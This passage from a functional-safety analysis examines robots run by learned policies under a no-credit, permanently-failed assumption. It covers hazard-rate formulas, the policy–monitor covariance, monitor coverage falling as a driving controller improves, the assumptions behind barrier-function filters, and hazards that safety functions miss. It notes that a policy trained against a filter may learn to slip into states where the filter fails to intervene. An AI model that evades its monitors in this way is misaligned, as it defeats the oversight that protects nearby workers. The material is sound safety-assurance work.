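| One per 150,000 entries | 0.06 | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 34-fold |

The last row is about the most that IEC 61508 lets an analyst claim for an uncertified controller.

Assuming that the policy is dangerous at one entry in 1,000, rather than at every entry, lowers the hazard rate by only 11%. A failed safety function stays failed until a test finds it, and the next test may be many months away. With no credit for the policy, the next demand on the safety function arrives after about 40 minutes of operation. With one dangerous command per 1,000 entries, it arrives after about 40 days, which is still usually before the test. The test usually finds the failure in time only if dangerous commands are years apart. At one per 100,000 entries, for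 example, the average wait is 11 years.

Crediting the policy starts to matter at around two demands per test interval, where the low-demand and high-demand approximations give the same result. Lundteigen and colleagues note that the 1998 edition of IEC 61508 used this ratio as one of its boundaries between low-demand and high-demand mode. For the picking robot, this ratio corresponds to one dangerous command in 4,500 entries.

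Another published formula gives an even smaller benefit for modest credit. Analog Devices quotes the Henley–Kumamoto equation, λ[1 − e^(−δT/2)], from IEC's *Assignment of safety integrity requirements* (2022), a technical report on how to choose the required level of a safety function. The equation in effect assumes that every failure happens halfway through the test interval. It reduces the hazard rate by about 1% for one dangerous command per 1,000 entries, and gives the same 23-fold reduction for one per 100,000.

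Both formulas assume that harmless entries never expose a failure. But if a person steps in and the arm keeps picking, that person may notice the fault and report it before the policy does anything dangerous. If every harmless entry exposed the failure, a policy with one dangerous command per 1,000 entries would lower the hazard rate 1,000-fold. If one harmless entry in ten did so, the reduction would be about 100-fold.

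To use this effect, an analyst would need evidence that people notice and report such faults, or an automatic check that the arm has stopped after each entry. Lundteigen and colleagues recommend counting successful responses to demands as tests, alongside regular testing, but call for industry guidance on how to do it. The figure for no credit does not depend on any of this, because the analysis already treats the first entry after a failure as a hazardous event.

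Crediting the policy also makes the calculated hazard rate more sensitive to errors in the assumed rate of dangerous commands. If an analyst assumed one dangerous command per 100,000 entries and the true figure were one per 10,000, the hazard rate would be almost eight times the calculated value. *The Unverifiable Demand Rate*, a paper from the functional safety consultancy exida, describes the same problem in process plants. Designers there cannot validate an assumed demand rate before operation begins, and a higher actual rate can push hazardous events above the tolerable limit. The picking robot's developers could test the policy beforehand, but claiming a lower rate of dangerous commands would require more testing. The table's figures also hold only if the remaining dangerous commands are no harder for the safety function to stop than any others.

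Using a more reliable safety function is often a simpler way to lower the hazard rate than crediting the policy. The hazard rate is proportional to λ, so halving λ halves the hazard rate at any frequency of demands. Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency-stop design with a PFH of 7.35 × 10⁻⁹. A protective stop with that PFH would lower the picking robot's hazard-rate ceiling about 24-fold without any claim about the policy. That is slightly more than the reduction from crediting the policy with one dangerous command per 100,000 entries.

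### What the calculation leaves out

The 1.1 × 10⁻³ figure covers only the robot's own safety function and excludes the PFHs of the laser scanner and the separate safety controller. *The dual aspects of robot safety* (Brandt, 2023), an article from Universal Robots, gives the usual limit for the entire function as 10⁻⁶ per hour. The arm uses 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ of this, which leaves 8.2 × 10⁻⁷ for everything else. If the scanner and controller used all of that, the ceiling would rise to 6 × 10⁻³ hazardous events per cell per year, or six a year across 1,000 cells.

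In the formula, λ includes only the dangerous failures missed by diagnostics, the automatic checks that look for faults while the machine runs. To catch a failure in time, the checks must find it and stop the robot before the next entry. With people entering every 40 minutes, a daily check would usually be too late. If a single-channel function had a total dangerous failure rate of 1.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour and its diagnostics caught 90% of those failures in time, λ would be 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. A published PFH already reflects the manufacturer's diagnostics, so an analyst should not subtract their benefit again.

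Many robot safety functions have two channels, either of which can stop the machine, and the formula treats them as one unit. That is reasonable for common-cause failures, which Hokstad's results cover, but independent failures behave differently. In Tveit's two-channel model, a demand reveals when one channel has failed and the other still works, so frequent demands lead to earlier repairs. As demands become more common, the hazard rate from independent failures rises and then falls. Eisinger, Oliveira and colleagues (2015) warn that standard PFH formulas may understate the risk of such systems at intermediate demand rates. The picking robot's 9,000 entries a year put it well above that range, but a cell that people enter a few times a year could fall within it.

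Specification errors could matter much more than any of these refinements. The rate λ describes hardware that works at first and fails at a random time. A scanner whose protective field is too short has a systematic fault. From the first day, it fails in the same way every time someone approaches through the gap. A test that only checks whether the scanner follows its settings will not find the error. In TS 63394, IEC accepts that engineers usually cannot quantify resistance to such faults precisely.

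Even a small gap would account for nearly all of the hazard rate. If it left one entry in 10,000 unprotected, the permanently-failed assumption would give 0.9 hazardous events a year, more than 800 times the ceiling calculated from the PFH. Crediting the policy would also have a much larger effect here, because the gap is always open and hazardous events are therefore proportional to dangerous commands. If the policy issued one dangerous command per 1,000 entries, there would be 1,000 times fewer hazardous events than under the permanently-failed assumption.

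IEC's technical report on choosing safety levels defines a hazardous event as one that can cause harm, but sets the tolerable limit as a rate of actual harm of a given severity. To convert the rate of hazardous events into a rate of harm, the analyst has to estimate whether the person could avoid the blow and how badly it would hurt them. If one hazardous event in ten were fatal, for example, the picking robot's ceiling would correspond to about 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ deaths a year per cell, or roughly one death every nine years across 1,000 cells. The analyst should not reduce this figure again for the time when nobody is near the robot, because the calculation already counts only moments when someone is within reach. Certified limits on speed and force can justify assuming a milder injury, but the fact that the policy usually moves the robot gently cannot, because the safety argument gives the policy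 no credit.

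## Does the assumption cover the worst a policy can do?

Treating the learned policy as permanently failed sets the frequency of dangerous commands as high as it can go, but it doesn't specify the situations in which those commands arrive. A safety function may work much better in some situations than in others, so the assumption may not cover the worst a policy can do.

The hazard-rate formula could leave this out because a random hardware fault disables the stop in every situation. A systematic fault may make the stop fail only in some situations. For example, a stop might come too late when the arm is fully extended with a heavy item, but in time when the arm is folded and empty.

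### Joint failure and the covariance term

Let x stand for a situation at the picking robot: where the person is, how the arm is positioned and moving, and what it is carrying. Let a(x) be the probability that the policy issues a dangerous command in situation x, and b(x) the probability that the safety function then fails to prevent the harm. If only the situation links the two failures, both occur in situation x with probability a(x)b(x). The average over all situations is

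**E[a(x)b(x)] = E[a]E[b] + Cov(a, b)**

The covariance, Cov(a, b), is positive when the policy and the safety function tend to fail in the same situations. Suppose each fails at one entry in 1,000 on average. With no covariance, both fail at one entry in a million, which at 9,000 entries a year means once in 111 years. If they always fail at the same entries, both fail at one entry in 1,000, or nine times a year. Some overlap is plausible, because a person half hidden behind a stack of bins is hard for both the policy's cameras and a laser scanner to detect.

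Software engineers learned to distrust the first of these figures from experiments with separately written versions of the same program. The versions did not fail independently, and later models explained this by the fact that some inputs are harder than others for everyone (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012, *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*). *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2020) therefore advises developers who add diverse components around a learned one not to assume independent failures, and to estimate the correlation from experimental data where they can.

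Setting a(x) = 1 in every situation makes it a constant, so its covariance with b(x) is zero and the joint failure probability becomes E[b]. This is an upper limit for any real policy facing the same situations, because a(x) is at most 1 and so a(x)b(x) is at most b(x). In the example, the limit is one entry in 1,000, which is correct if the failures overlap completely and an overestimate otherwise.

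The main strength of the permanently-failed assumption is that an analyst needs only E[b]. Crediting the policy would require knowing how often it fails and how its failures correlate with those of the safety function, which is very hard to measure.

### How the policy changes the average

E[b] is an average over situations, weighted by how often each one arises, and the policy influences the weights. The arm's pose, speed and load at the moment someone steps in result from the policy's earlier commands. The policy also affects why people enter. If it drops items, people come in and crouch to pick them up, and if it jams, they come to the edge of the bin.

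Suppose every situation is either easy or hard. The safety function fails with probability 10⁻⁴ in easy situations and 0.1 in hard ones. Under the present policy, 0.1% of entries are hard, and after retraining 10% are.

- Before: 0.999 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.001 × 0.1 ≈ 2.0 × 10⁻⁴
- After: 0.9 × 10⁻⁴ + 0.1 × 0.1 ≈ 1.0 × 10⁻²

The average failure probability rises about 50-fold, even though the safety function is unchanged. If the policy issued a dangerous command at every entry, the picking robot would go from about 2 unprevented events a year to about 91. These probabilities are invented, and no real cell should have a situation as bad as the hard one, but the shift itself could easily happen. For instance, a retrained policy might save time by waiting at full stretch over the front of the bin instead of returning to a folded position, which would look like an improvement in its developers' tests.

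An analyst who measured b in trials with the old policy and then set a(x) = 1 would get 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. That figure covers all policies that produce the old mix of situations, but no others.

Popov and Strigini (2010), in *Assessing asymmetric fault-tolerant software*, worked out the general theory for a main program whose output a checker inspects for errors. In their illustration, the program calculates sin(x) for x between 0 and 2, and the checker raises an alarm if the result is above 1 or noticeably above x. A broken program that always returned 1.2 would set off the alarm every time, while one that always returned 0 never would. Both programs are wrong for practically every x, so both are close to permanently failed, yet the checker's coverage is 1 for the first and 0 for the second.

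Popov and Strigini conclude that coverage has no definite value until someone specifies the main program or a population of possible programs. Depending on the program, coverage could in principle be anywhere between 0 and 1, although they think the extremes are unlikely.

Their example also affects how an analyst should read "the most dangerous command", which has to mean the command the safety function handles worst. The command that would do the most harm if nothing stopped it may be easy to stop. A full-speed swing breaks a speed limit at once, whereas a slow push that traps a hand against the bin may stay below that limit throughout.

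Testers sometimes estimate coverage by injecting artificial faults, but the same theory limits what they can learn this way. Popov and Strigini accept the method for radiation damage to computer chips because stronger radiation produces the same mix of faults, only faster. They see no such reason to trust it for design faults. Similarly, a tester who feeds random violent commands to the picking robot learns how well the protective stop handles those commands, but a trained policy's mistakes may be quite different.

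### Using the worst case instead of the average

A bound that holds for every policy has to use the largest value of b(x) over all the situations that any sequence of commands could bring about. Retraining cannot break such a bound, because an average cannot exceed its largest term. In the two-situation example, the largest value is 0.1, which would mean 900 unprevented events a year. A bound that high is useless as a safety case, but it shows that engineers have to eliminate the hard situation, however rare it is today.

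Machine builders already assume the worst case for stopping distances. In Ding and colleagues' light-curtain cell, the worst-case stopping time determines the detection distance. If the integrator of the picking cell sizes the scanner's field for the arm at full speed, full reach and full load, the arm stops in time from any pose the policy could choose. In this respect, b(x) no longer depends on the policy.

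The premise is that coverage is complete for every situation inside the envelope, so it does not matter how often each situation arises. A weaker version based on a success rate from trials would hold only for the policy used in those trials, or for a policy shown to produce a mix of situations no harder than the one in the trials.

Harm cannot be more frequent than dangerous commands, so the old figure of 2.0 × 10⁻⁴ remains an upper limit for any policy that issues a dangerous command at fewer than one entry in 5,000, even if the safety function fails every time. A defender of the weaker version could therefore reply that the figure will still be too high in practice, because real policies are seldom dangerous. But this reply depends on a claim about how often the policy is dangerous. That claim needs evidence like any other credit, and the argument was meant to do without credit for the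 policy.

### Littlewood and Rushby's bound

Another way to avoid averages is to ask whether the safety function has any design fault at all. Littlewood and Rushby developed this idea from the difficulty of assessing the protection system at Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station. The system had two channels, either of which could shut down the reactor. The main channel ran about 100,000 lines of software, and assessors required it to fail no more than once in 1,000 demands. The backup was hard-wired and much simpler, so an engineer might plausibly claim that it had no design faults.

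Let A be the complex channel and B the simple one. Let p_A be the probability that A fails on a randomly chosen demand, and p_B the probability that B is imperfect, meaning that its design would fail on at least one demand. The bound follows in four steps.

1. The system fails only if A fails. A perfect B never fails, so B must also be imperfect.
2. Assume, pessimistically, that an imperfect B fails whenever A does. The probability of system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
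3. B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design and does not vary from one demand to the next. If p_A and p_B are known, learning that B is imperfect gives no information about whether A will fail on this particular demand.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

**P(system fails on a demand) ≤ p_A × p_B**

The result is attractive because it has no covariance term. A calculation for two ordinary channels would need one even if assessors knew both failure probabilities exactly. In practice assessors don't know p_A and p_B, and their doubts about the two may be linked, so Littlewood and Rushby add a separate allowance for causes common to both channels.

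For the picking robot, A is the policy and B is the protective stop. Treating the policy as permanently failed sets p_A to 1, so the bound becomes p_B, the probability that the design of the safety function contains a fault. Values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ are credible for a simple and thoroughly verified channel, according to work that Littlewood and Rushby cite. Their example uses 10⁻³ for p_A, 10⁻² for p_B and 10⁻⁵ for common causes, which gives a bound of about 2 × 10⁻⁵. Setting p_A to 1 raises the bound to about 10⁻², which is 500 times higher.

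A bound of 10⁻² means a 1% chance that the design is faulty, combined with the pessimistic assumption that a faulty design fails every time. It does not mean that the stop fails at one entry in 100. Cells built to the same design share any design fault, so the most likely outcome by far across 1,000 cells is no failures of this kind, but if the design is faulty, every cell has the same weakness. The bound excludes random hardware failures, which an analyst has to add from the safety function's failure rate.

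The probability p_B is defined without reference to the policy. If the safety function is perfect in this sense, b(x) is zero in every situation, so retraining cannot shift the robot towards situations that the function handles badly.

However, Littlewood and Rushby do not extend perfection to everything a monitor does. A monitor responds to some measurable sign of danger, and they treat the match between the sign and the danger as a matter of reliability because it varies from one demand to another. Their example is an Airbus A300 that stalled repeatedly in 1997. An onboard monitor, working as designed, treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as faulty data and triggered a reset. The roll rates were real, and the reset blanked the pilots' main instruments while they were trying to recover. At the picking cell, an interrupted laser beam is the sign that a person is within reach, and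 it may be more reliable for some ways of approaching the arm than for others.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, relax the requirement of perfection. They call a channel quasi-perfect if its failure probability is below a value ε small enough that the channel will probably never fail in its working life. If p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound becomes ε(1 − p_B) + p_A p_B. For a reactor protection channel with about 100 demands in 50 years, they suggest an ε of about 10⁻⁴, which gives 99% confidence of seeing no failure. The picking robot's stop would face 90,000 demands in ten years, so it would need an ε of about 10⁻⁷ for the same confidence.

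Quasi-perfection is easier to support with test results than perfection, because a long run without failures can't rule out a very small failure probability. But the failure probability compared with ε is an average over demands, so it depends on which demands the policy creates. A stop that is quasi-perfect with one policy may not be with another, unless its failure probability stays below ε in every situation.

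### An experiment with five driving controllers

In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether improving a controller can make a safety monitor less effective. They trained a neural network to drive a simulated car through a city and saved it at five stages of training as controllers C1 to C5. A separate monitor detected obstacles with a laser sensor that the controller did not use, and triggered emergency braking when a collision threatened. The monitor contained no machine learning and stayed the same throughout.

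The test set had 2,400 scenarios, combining 150 starting points, four levels of traffic and four random seeds. Every controller first drove every scenario without the monitor until it crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the recorded commands with the monitor connected and let it brake during the last two seconds before each crash. Without the replay, an earlier false alarm could have slowed the car and changed the rest of the trip, so the monitor might not have faced the same crash. Coverage was the share of crashes that the monitor prevented.

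The table gives crashes per kilometre without and with the monitor for two of the four traffic levels.

| Controller | Default traffic: without | Coverage | With | Vehicles doubled: without | Coverage | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 0.95 | 0.76 | 0.228 | 0.96 | 0.71 | 0.278 |
| C2 | 0.50 | 0.76 | 0.120 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.173 |
| C3 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.205 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.220 |
| C4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.151 | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.213 |
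| C5 | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.125 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.204 |

In default traffic, coverage fell from 0.76 with C1 to 0.57 with C5, the safest controller. C5 had the lowest coverage at all four traffic levels. It had learned to avoid many of the crashes that the monitor could have prevented, so a larger share of the remaining crashes were too hard for the monitor to prevent.

In one comparison, with twice as many vehicles on the road, the loss of coverage outweighed the improvement in driving. C5 crashed 26% less often than C2 without the monitor, but 18% more often than C2 when the monitor was connected.

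Calculating C5's crash rate with the monitor from the coverage measured with C2 underestimates it. Averaged over the four traffic levels, the calculated rate is 0.107 crashes per kilometre, but the observed rate was 0.174.

The results are less alarming if the analyst starts from the worst controller. With the monitor connected, C1 crashed more often than any later version at every traffic level, so its crash rate would have served as an upper limit for all of them. This limit held even though the share of crashes that got past the monitor rose from 24% to 43% in default traffic, because C5 needed the monitor much less often. A no-credit argument cannot rely on that reduced need, because doing so would give the controller credit.

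Terrosi and colleagues describe their experiment as proof that the effect exists, and do not offer their numbers as predictions for any real vehicle. Their car was immature and unrealistically dangerous even at the end of training, which let them count many crashes in a reasonable time. They also set up the replay so that the monitor could only prevent crashes, whereas a real monitor can also cause them by braking unnecessarily. The experiment does not show how common such surprises are, but a safety argument cannot simply assume that they won't happen.

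Their monitor also missed about a quarter of crashes even with the controllers that suited it best. A protective stop with a properly sized field leaves far fewer hard situations for a policy to drift into, so the effect should be smaller there.

### Later tests on simulated robots

Two studies from late 2026 look at similar questions with robot arms, measuring how well a fixed mechanism works with different policies. Neither involves a certified safety function or injuries to people.

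In *When Better Policies Leave Harder Failures* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a simulated arm tried to place a cube in a tray, and a vision-language model judged from a camera image whether it had succeeded. A typical failure was a hover, in which the gripper still held the cube above the floor of the tray. Training raised the success rate from 66.8% to 97.0% and cut hovers from 15.9% of attempts to 1.8%. The judge stayed the same, but after training it accepted 50.0% of hovers as successes, up from 31.1%.

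The reason was that the low camera couldn't see the gap beneath a cube hovering below the rim of the tray. In a separate test, the judge accepted 148 of 160 hovers below the rim and none of 160 above it. Training had removed proportionally more of the high hovers, so low ones made up a larger share of those that remained.

The overall result still improved in this case, because undetected hovers fell from 5.0% of attempts to 0.9%. Guan and colleagues also warn that they showed the effect with only one combination of judge, task and camera. Their policy was a scripted controller with a few learned settings. It used the same height setting for releasing and holding the cube, which may have produced the low hovers, and a neural policy might behave differently.

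In *Detecting Is Not Choosing*, Bolla (2026) put the same safety filter on three vision-language-action models. The filter simulates the policy's proposed movement. If that movement would break a safety rule, the filter looks for a better one among the policy's other proposals and two simple retreat movements. The rules forbid things like pushing other objects aside or pressing too hard.

On one set of ten tasks, the filter raised the share of safe episodes from 70.5% to 94.0% for the policy π0.5 and from 40.4% to 63.4% for π0-FAST. It therefore removed about 80% of π0.5's unsafe episodes but only 39% of π0-FAST's. Coverage was higher for the safer policy, the opposite of the pattern in the driving experiment, so coverage depends on the policy but a better policy does not always lower it.

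The filter also depends on the policy more directly, because it chooses among the policy's own proposals. In more than 40% of the cases where π0.5's intended movement was unsafe, none of the 64 alternatives it proposed was safe. An argument that treats the policy as permanently failed therefore can't be based on such a filter. The retreat movements and a protective stop don't have this weakness.

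### Safety filters that work for any command

As in the Simplex architecture, some filters come with a mathematical proof that the robot stays safe whatever the policy commands. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) describes the usual form, in which the filter takes the robot's state and the proposed action and returns the closest action that meets the safety requirements.

 The proof usually rests on a barrier function B, which is positive or zero in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Let the robot's state x change as ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u, where u is the command. The filter allows only commands for which

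**∇B(x)·(f(x) + g(x)u) + α(B(x)) ≥ 0**

The first term is the rate at which B changes, and α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. B may fall while the robot is well inside the safe region, but the allowed rate of decrease shrinks to zero as B approaches zero. A robot that starts in the safe region therefore stays there. The policy's command affects only which of the allowed commands the filter picks, so the proof holds for every policy.

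For example, suppose the arm moves towards a person at v metres per second, has d metres left before it gets too close, and the filter requires v ≤ 2d. When d is 0.5, the arm may approach at up to 1 metre per second, so if the policy commands 2, the filter sends 1 instead. When d is 0.1, the limit is 0.2 metres per second.

This rule is safe only if the person stands still. If the person walks towards the arm at 1.6 metres per second, the requirement becomes v + 1.6 ≤ 2d, and at half a metre the arm would have to back away at at least 0.6 metres per second. A filter that assumes the person is stationary would still let the arm advance at 1 metre per second, and its proof would remain formally valid under that assumption.

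Proofs of this kind replace assumptions about the policy with assumptions about the robot, its surroundings and the filter's computer. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) states its assumptions clearly. Its monitor needs no access to the controller. At regular intervals, the monitor calculates a region that should contain all the robot's movement in the near future and checks that the barrier conditions hold throughout it. If the monitor observes the robot every 50 milliseconds and the robot needs one second to stop, the region has to cover the next 1.1 seconds.

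The theorem guarantees a warning in time under three conditions: the movement stays inside the predicted region, the check is correct, and each calculation finishes before the next observation. The guarantee covers every policy only if the predicted region contains the movement under any command. A region based on the motors' limits would do so, but one extrapolated from the policy's usual behaviour would not.

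The survey *Physical AI* (2026) adds that a filter needs up-to-date estimates of the robot's state with justified error limits, a corrective action that is physically possible, and a fallback for when its calculation fails. A proof for continuous time may not hold for a computer that samples the state at intervals and acts after a delay.

Bolla's experiments show how much these conditions can matter. The filter used an exact copy of the simulation as its model, but it lost 70% of its safety gain on one set of tasks and 34% on another when the object positions it received were off by a median of about 3 millimetres. It was also too slow for real use on the test computer. It took 5 to 8 seconds to check the alternatives to an unsafe movement, while the robot carries out a new set of actions every quarter of a second.

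Cameras make it harder to write down an exact model, so some researchers train the filter too. The filter can then depend on the policy again, through its training data. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) explains that a filter trained on the movements of a cautious safety policy gives poor estimates when a different policy explores other states and actions. It proposes training on movements from both policies, which improves the filter for the second policy but offers no guarantee for others.

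In *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026), task policies train with the filter already in place and learn to avoid unnecessary interventions. The theory assumes a perfect filter, but the deployed one approximates it with a learned estimate of safety and a learned fallback. A policy that learns to avoid interventions might do so by staying safe, or by moving into situations where the filter fails to intervene. Terrosi and colleagues raise the related question of whether training a controller on its monitor's alerts would reduce coverage further, but their experiment did not test this.

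The picking robot's protective stop can offer a guarantee that holds for every policy, using a much simpler model. The model needs upper limits on how long the arm takes to stop and how fast people approach. Neither limit depends on what the policy has learned, but both can be wrong. For example, the 1.8-metre detection distance in the light-curtain cell allows only for walking speed. Someone running at 3 metres per second would cover 3.3 metres in the 1.1 seconds between detection and standstill, reaching the robot while it was still moving.

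## Which hazards can the safety functions not detect or stop?

The picking robot's protective stop keeps a moving arm from hitting someone, but the robot can still drop an item on somebody's foot, or put two incompatible chemicals in the same bin hours before anyone opens it. Safety functions respond only to the quantities they measure, so an analyst who gives the learned policy no credit has to look for harm that can happen while all those quantities stay within their limits.

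### What the safety functions measure

The certified safety functions on Universal Robots' arms limit the position and speed of each joint, the position, tilt and speed of the tool, and the arm's force, momentum, mechanical power, stopping time and stopping distance. An external device such as a laser scanner detects whether someone is in a monitored area. Neither the arm's safety functions nor the external device detects what the gripper is holding or what the robot is doing with it.

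| Quantity within its limit | What the policy can still do |
|---|---|
| Tool position | Hold a long item that sticks out past the boundary |
| Speed | Drop an item, which then speeds up as it falls |
| Force | Press with a corner or a blade, so that the same force acts on a smaller area |
| Stopping time and distance | Lift a load heavier than the one in the tests or calculations |
| Separation | Leave something dangerous behind for a person who arrives later |
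| All of them | Carry out a harmful task with ordinary movements |

The safety function may also not control everything the robot does when it reaches a limit. When a Universal Robots arm exceeds its force limit, the safety function stops it, and the standard controller then moves it back to its earlier position. An analyst who does not rely on uncertified control therefore has to assume that a trapped hand stays trapped until someone frees it.

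### Dropped and thrown items

A protective stop halts the arm but may not affect the gripper. On Universal Robots' arms, it does not affect the electrical connections at the tool, whereas an emergency stop cuts their power. If the gripper uses those connections, the policy may still be able to open it during a protective stop. During an emergency stop, such a gripper will drop the item if it needs power to hold it. A spring-closed gripper keeps its hold when it loses power, but the policy can still open it while the power is on.

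An item that falls one metre lands at 4.4 metres per second even if the arm was standing still, so limiting the arm's speed gives no protection from a dropped item. It does limit how far the policy can throw one. If the gripper releases an item at speed v and height h, and air resistance is negligible, the item lands at most this far away:

**R = (v/g)√(v² + 2gh)**

Here g is the acceleration due to gravity. From a height of one metre, the distance is about 0.5 metres at a release speed of 1 m/s, 1.6 metres at 3 m/s and 3.4 metres at 5 m/s. The 3.4 metres is almost twice the detection distance in Ding and colleagues' light-curtain cell, so the item could hit someone who had never triggered the sensor. The analyst therefore has to count people walking past as exposed, as well as those who step into the arm's reach.

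Drops can become common when a camera fails. In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) simulated camera faults with two vision-language-action models, π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T. With normal images, the models dropped the item in 0.7% to 2.0% of attempts. When the wrist camera went black just after the gripper had closed, GR00T dropped it in 6.7% of attempts, and a version that received no data about the robot's joints dropped it in 42.7%. A worker's hand over the lens can cause such a blackout, so the fault may occur when someone is close enough to get hurt.

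A frozen wrist image instead led GR00T to exceed a joint speed limit in 82.0% of attempts when the fault was present from the start. A certified speed limit would catch that behaviour, but it would not respond to a drop.

### Why contact limits depend on the tool and the path

For power and force limiting, engineers check the contact limits by measuring contacts with a particular tool, item and path, all of which a learned policy can change.

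A limit on measured force does not limit pressure, which is force divided by area. If the flat side of a carton presses on 10 square centimetres of skin with 100 newtons, the pressure is 10 newtons per square centimetre. If the policy grips the carton so that a corner of half a square centimetre leads, the same measured force produces 20 times the pressure. A blade can cut at a force far below the limit, and a hot item can burn someone with almost no force.

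The arm's path determines whether a person it hits can move away. ISO's technical specification for contact between people and robots allows twice as much force in a brief impact as in sustained clamping (Fan, Xu and colleagues, 2026, *SafeVLA-Bench*). A knock that is acceptable in open space may therefore be too hard beside a fixture, where the arm can trap the person.

The load matters too. In a simple model, the body part acts as a spring with stiffness k, and the energy of the impact compresses it. If the arm moves at speed v, the peak force is

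**F = v√(kμ), where 1/μ = 1/m_robot + 1/m_body**

The two masses are those of the robot's moving part and the body part it hits. If they are 10 and 40 kilograms, μ is 8 kilograms. If the policy has the robot pick up a 5-kilogram item, μ rises to 10.9 kilograms and the force at the same speed rises by 17%. The stiffness also depends on the path, because at head height the arm would hit bone instead of the softer torso.

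The integrator of a conventional cell can measure the contacts that occur along a known path. If the safety argument gives a learned policy no credit, the integrator has to test the smallest contact area, the heaviest item and the tightest clamping point together, at the highest permitted speed. A robot that handles cartons may pass at a slow but usable speed, but one that handles knives might fail at every useful speed.

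### Loads and postures outside the stopping tests

An arm takes longer to stop when its load is heavier or held further out. If an arm with moment of inertia I turns at angular speed ω and brakes with constant torque τ, it turns through an angle of Iω²/(2τ) before stopping. Suppose the arm itself contributes 6 kg·m² and the engineers tested it with 5 kilograms held 0.8 metres from the axis, for a total of 9.2 kg·m². If the policy lifts 8 kilograms and holds it at 1 metre, the total is 14 kg·m² and the arm turns 52% further before it stops.

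Universal Robots' certified safety functions for limiting stopping time and distance monitor the arm continuously and slow it down when it could no longer stop within the limit, so they adapt to changes in posture. But any calculation of stopping time or distance needs a value for the mass of the load, and the policy might pick up something heavier.

Long items cause a similar problem. Universal Robots' position boundaries monitor the tool flange, the elbow and up to two configurable points on the tool. If the policy grips a 60-centimetre rod by one end, the other end may be outside the boundary while every monitored point is inside. The far end can also move faster than the tool. If a tool point 0.8 metres from the axis of rotation moves at 1 metre per second, the far end of a rod pointing outwards moves at 1.75 metres per second. The scanner's protective field has to allow for both the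 extra reach and the extra speed.

### Why cutting power is not a safe state for a balancing robot

Losing power stops a fixed arm but makes a robot that balances on two legs fall over. ISO is drafting a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced.

A falling robot can do serious harm. If it falls like a rigid, uniform rod of height L that pivots at its feet, the top reaches the floor at √(3gL), which is about 7 metres per second for a height of 1.7 metres. Real robots bend at the joints, so this figure is rough, but limiting the walking speed would hardly change the impact speed. China's first six national standards for humanoid robots, which take effect on 1 April 2027, recommend a maximum speed of 0.5 metres per second near people, according to Beijing Daily's *从“各说各话”到“同尺可比”* (2026), but a robot moving within that limit could still lose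 power and fall on someone.

A protective stop for a humanoid robot has to end in a posture that is stable without power. In 2025, Agility Robotics gave its humanoid Digit a category 1 stop, which allows a controlled movement before the power goes off. Its successor, Digit 5, monitors for people and moves away, stops or sits down when it detects them. *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a promotional video in which the robot drops to its knees as a person comes round a corner.

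Sitting down prevents a fall only if the robot completes the movement. The balance controller has to keep working for those few seconds, and so does the system that detects people, which on Digit 5 uses cameras and AI algorithms. A safety argument that relies on sitting down therefore has to treat both as parts of the safety function and state how reliable they are.

The learned policy that chooses the robot's tasks can still count as permanently failed if a separate, certified controller takes over the balancing. As in the Simplex architecture, this controller needs a recovery region, the set of states from which it can seat the robot safely. A policy that may command anything could leave the robot in mid-stride, leaning forward with a heavy box, so the controller has to take over before the robot leaves this region.

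No ISO standard yet covers this. When ISO received the proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, the existing one for driverless trucks excluded balancing robots, ISO 10218 did not address the risks of a robot that moves around, and ISO 13482 did not apply to industrial sites. Work on the new standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, according to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026), so publication would come around mid-2028. In 2026 it reached the committee-draft stage, which comes before the ISO-wide vote. DIN, the German standards body, has a project to adopt it.

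Part 1 covers only the robot, and Part 2 will cover its use in particular applications. The draft also excludes hazards from dangerous loads such as acids and molten metal, so a manufacturer whose robot carries them would need a separate safety argument.

### Experiments that separate collisions from other harms

Much of the safety research on learned policies is about collisions. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu et al., 2025) describes a constraint layer called AEGIS that corrects a vision-language-action model's commands. A vision-language model uses the instruction and a camera image to pick the one object most likely to be in the way. Software then locates that object, encloses it and the gripper in ellipsoids, and uses a barrier function to change any command that would make the ellipsoids touch.

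Hu and colleagues tested their layer on SafeLIBERO, a benchmark they created by adding everyday objects as obstacles to 16 simulated tabletop tasks. Each task has one version with the obstacle near the target and one with it in the robot's path. They ran each of the 32 versions 50 times with different object positions, for 1,600 episodes. The table gives the results when the robot could both move and rotate its gripper.

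| | Episodes without a collision | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 17.1% | 57.8% |
| π0.5 with Hu and colleagues' layer | 68.9% | 67.5% |

The layer made collisions much rarer, but they still happened in 31% of episodes. Sometimes the software chose the wrong obstacle or underestimated its size, and sometimes another part of the arm hit something. The mathematical guarantee covers neither case, because it assumes accurate perception and the layer constrains only the gripper.

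On the longest tasks, the layer reduced the completion rate from 54.3% to 46.3%. Hu and colleagues observed that avoiding an obstacle can move the robot into positions that were rare in its training data, such as unusually high ones, where the policy may behave erratically. Avoiding a collision can also make another hazard worse, because the robot could then drop an item from a greater height.

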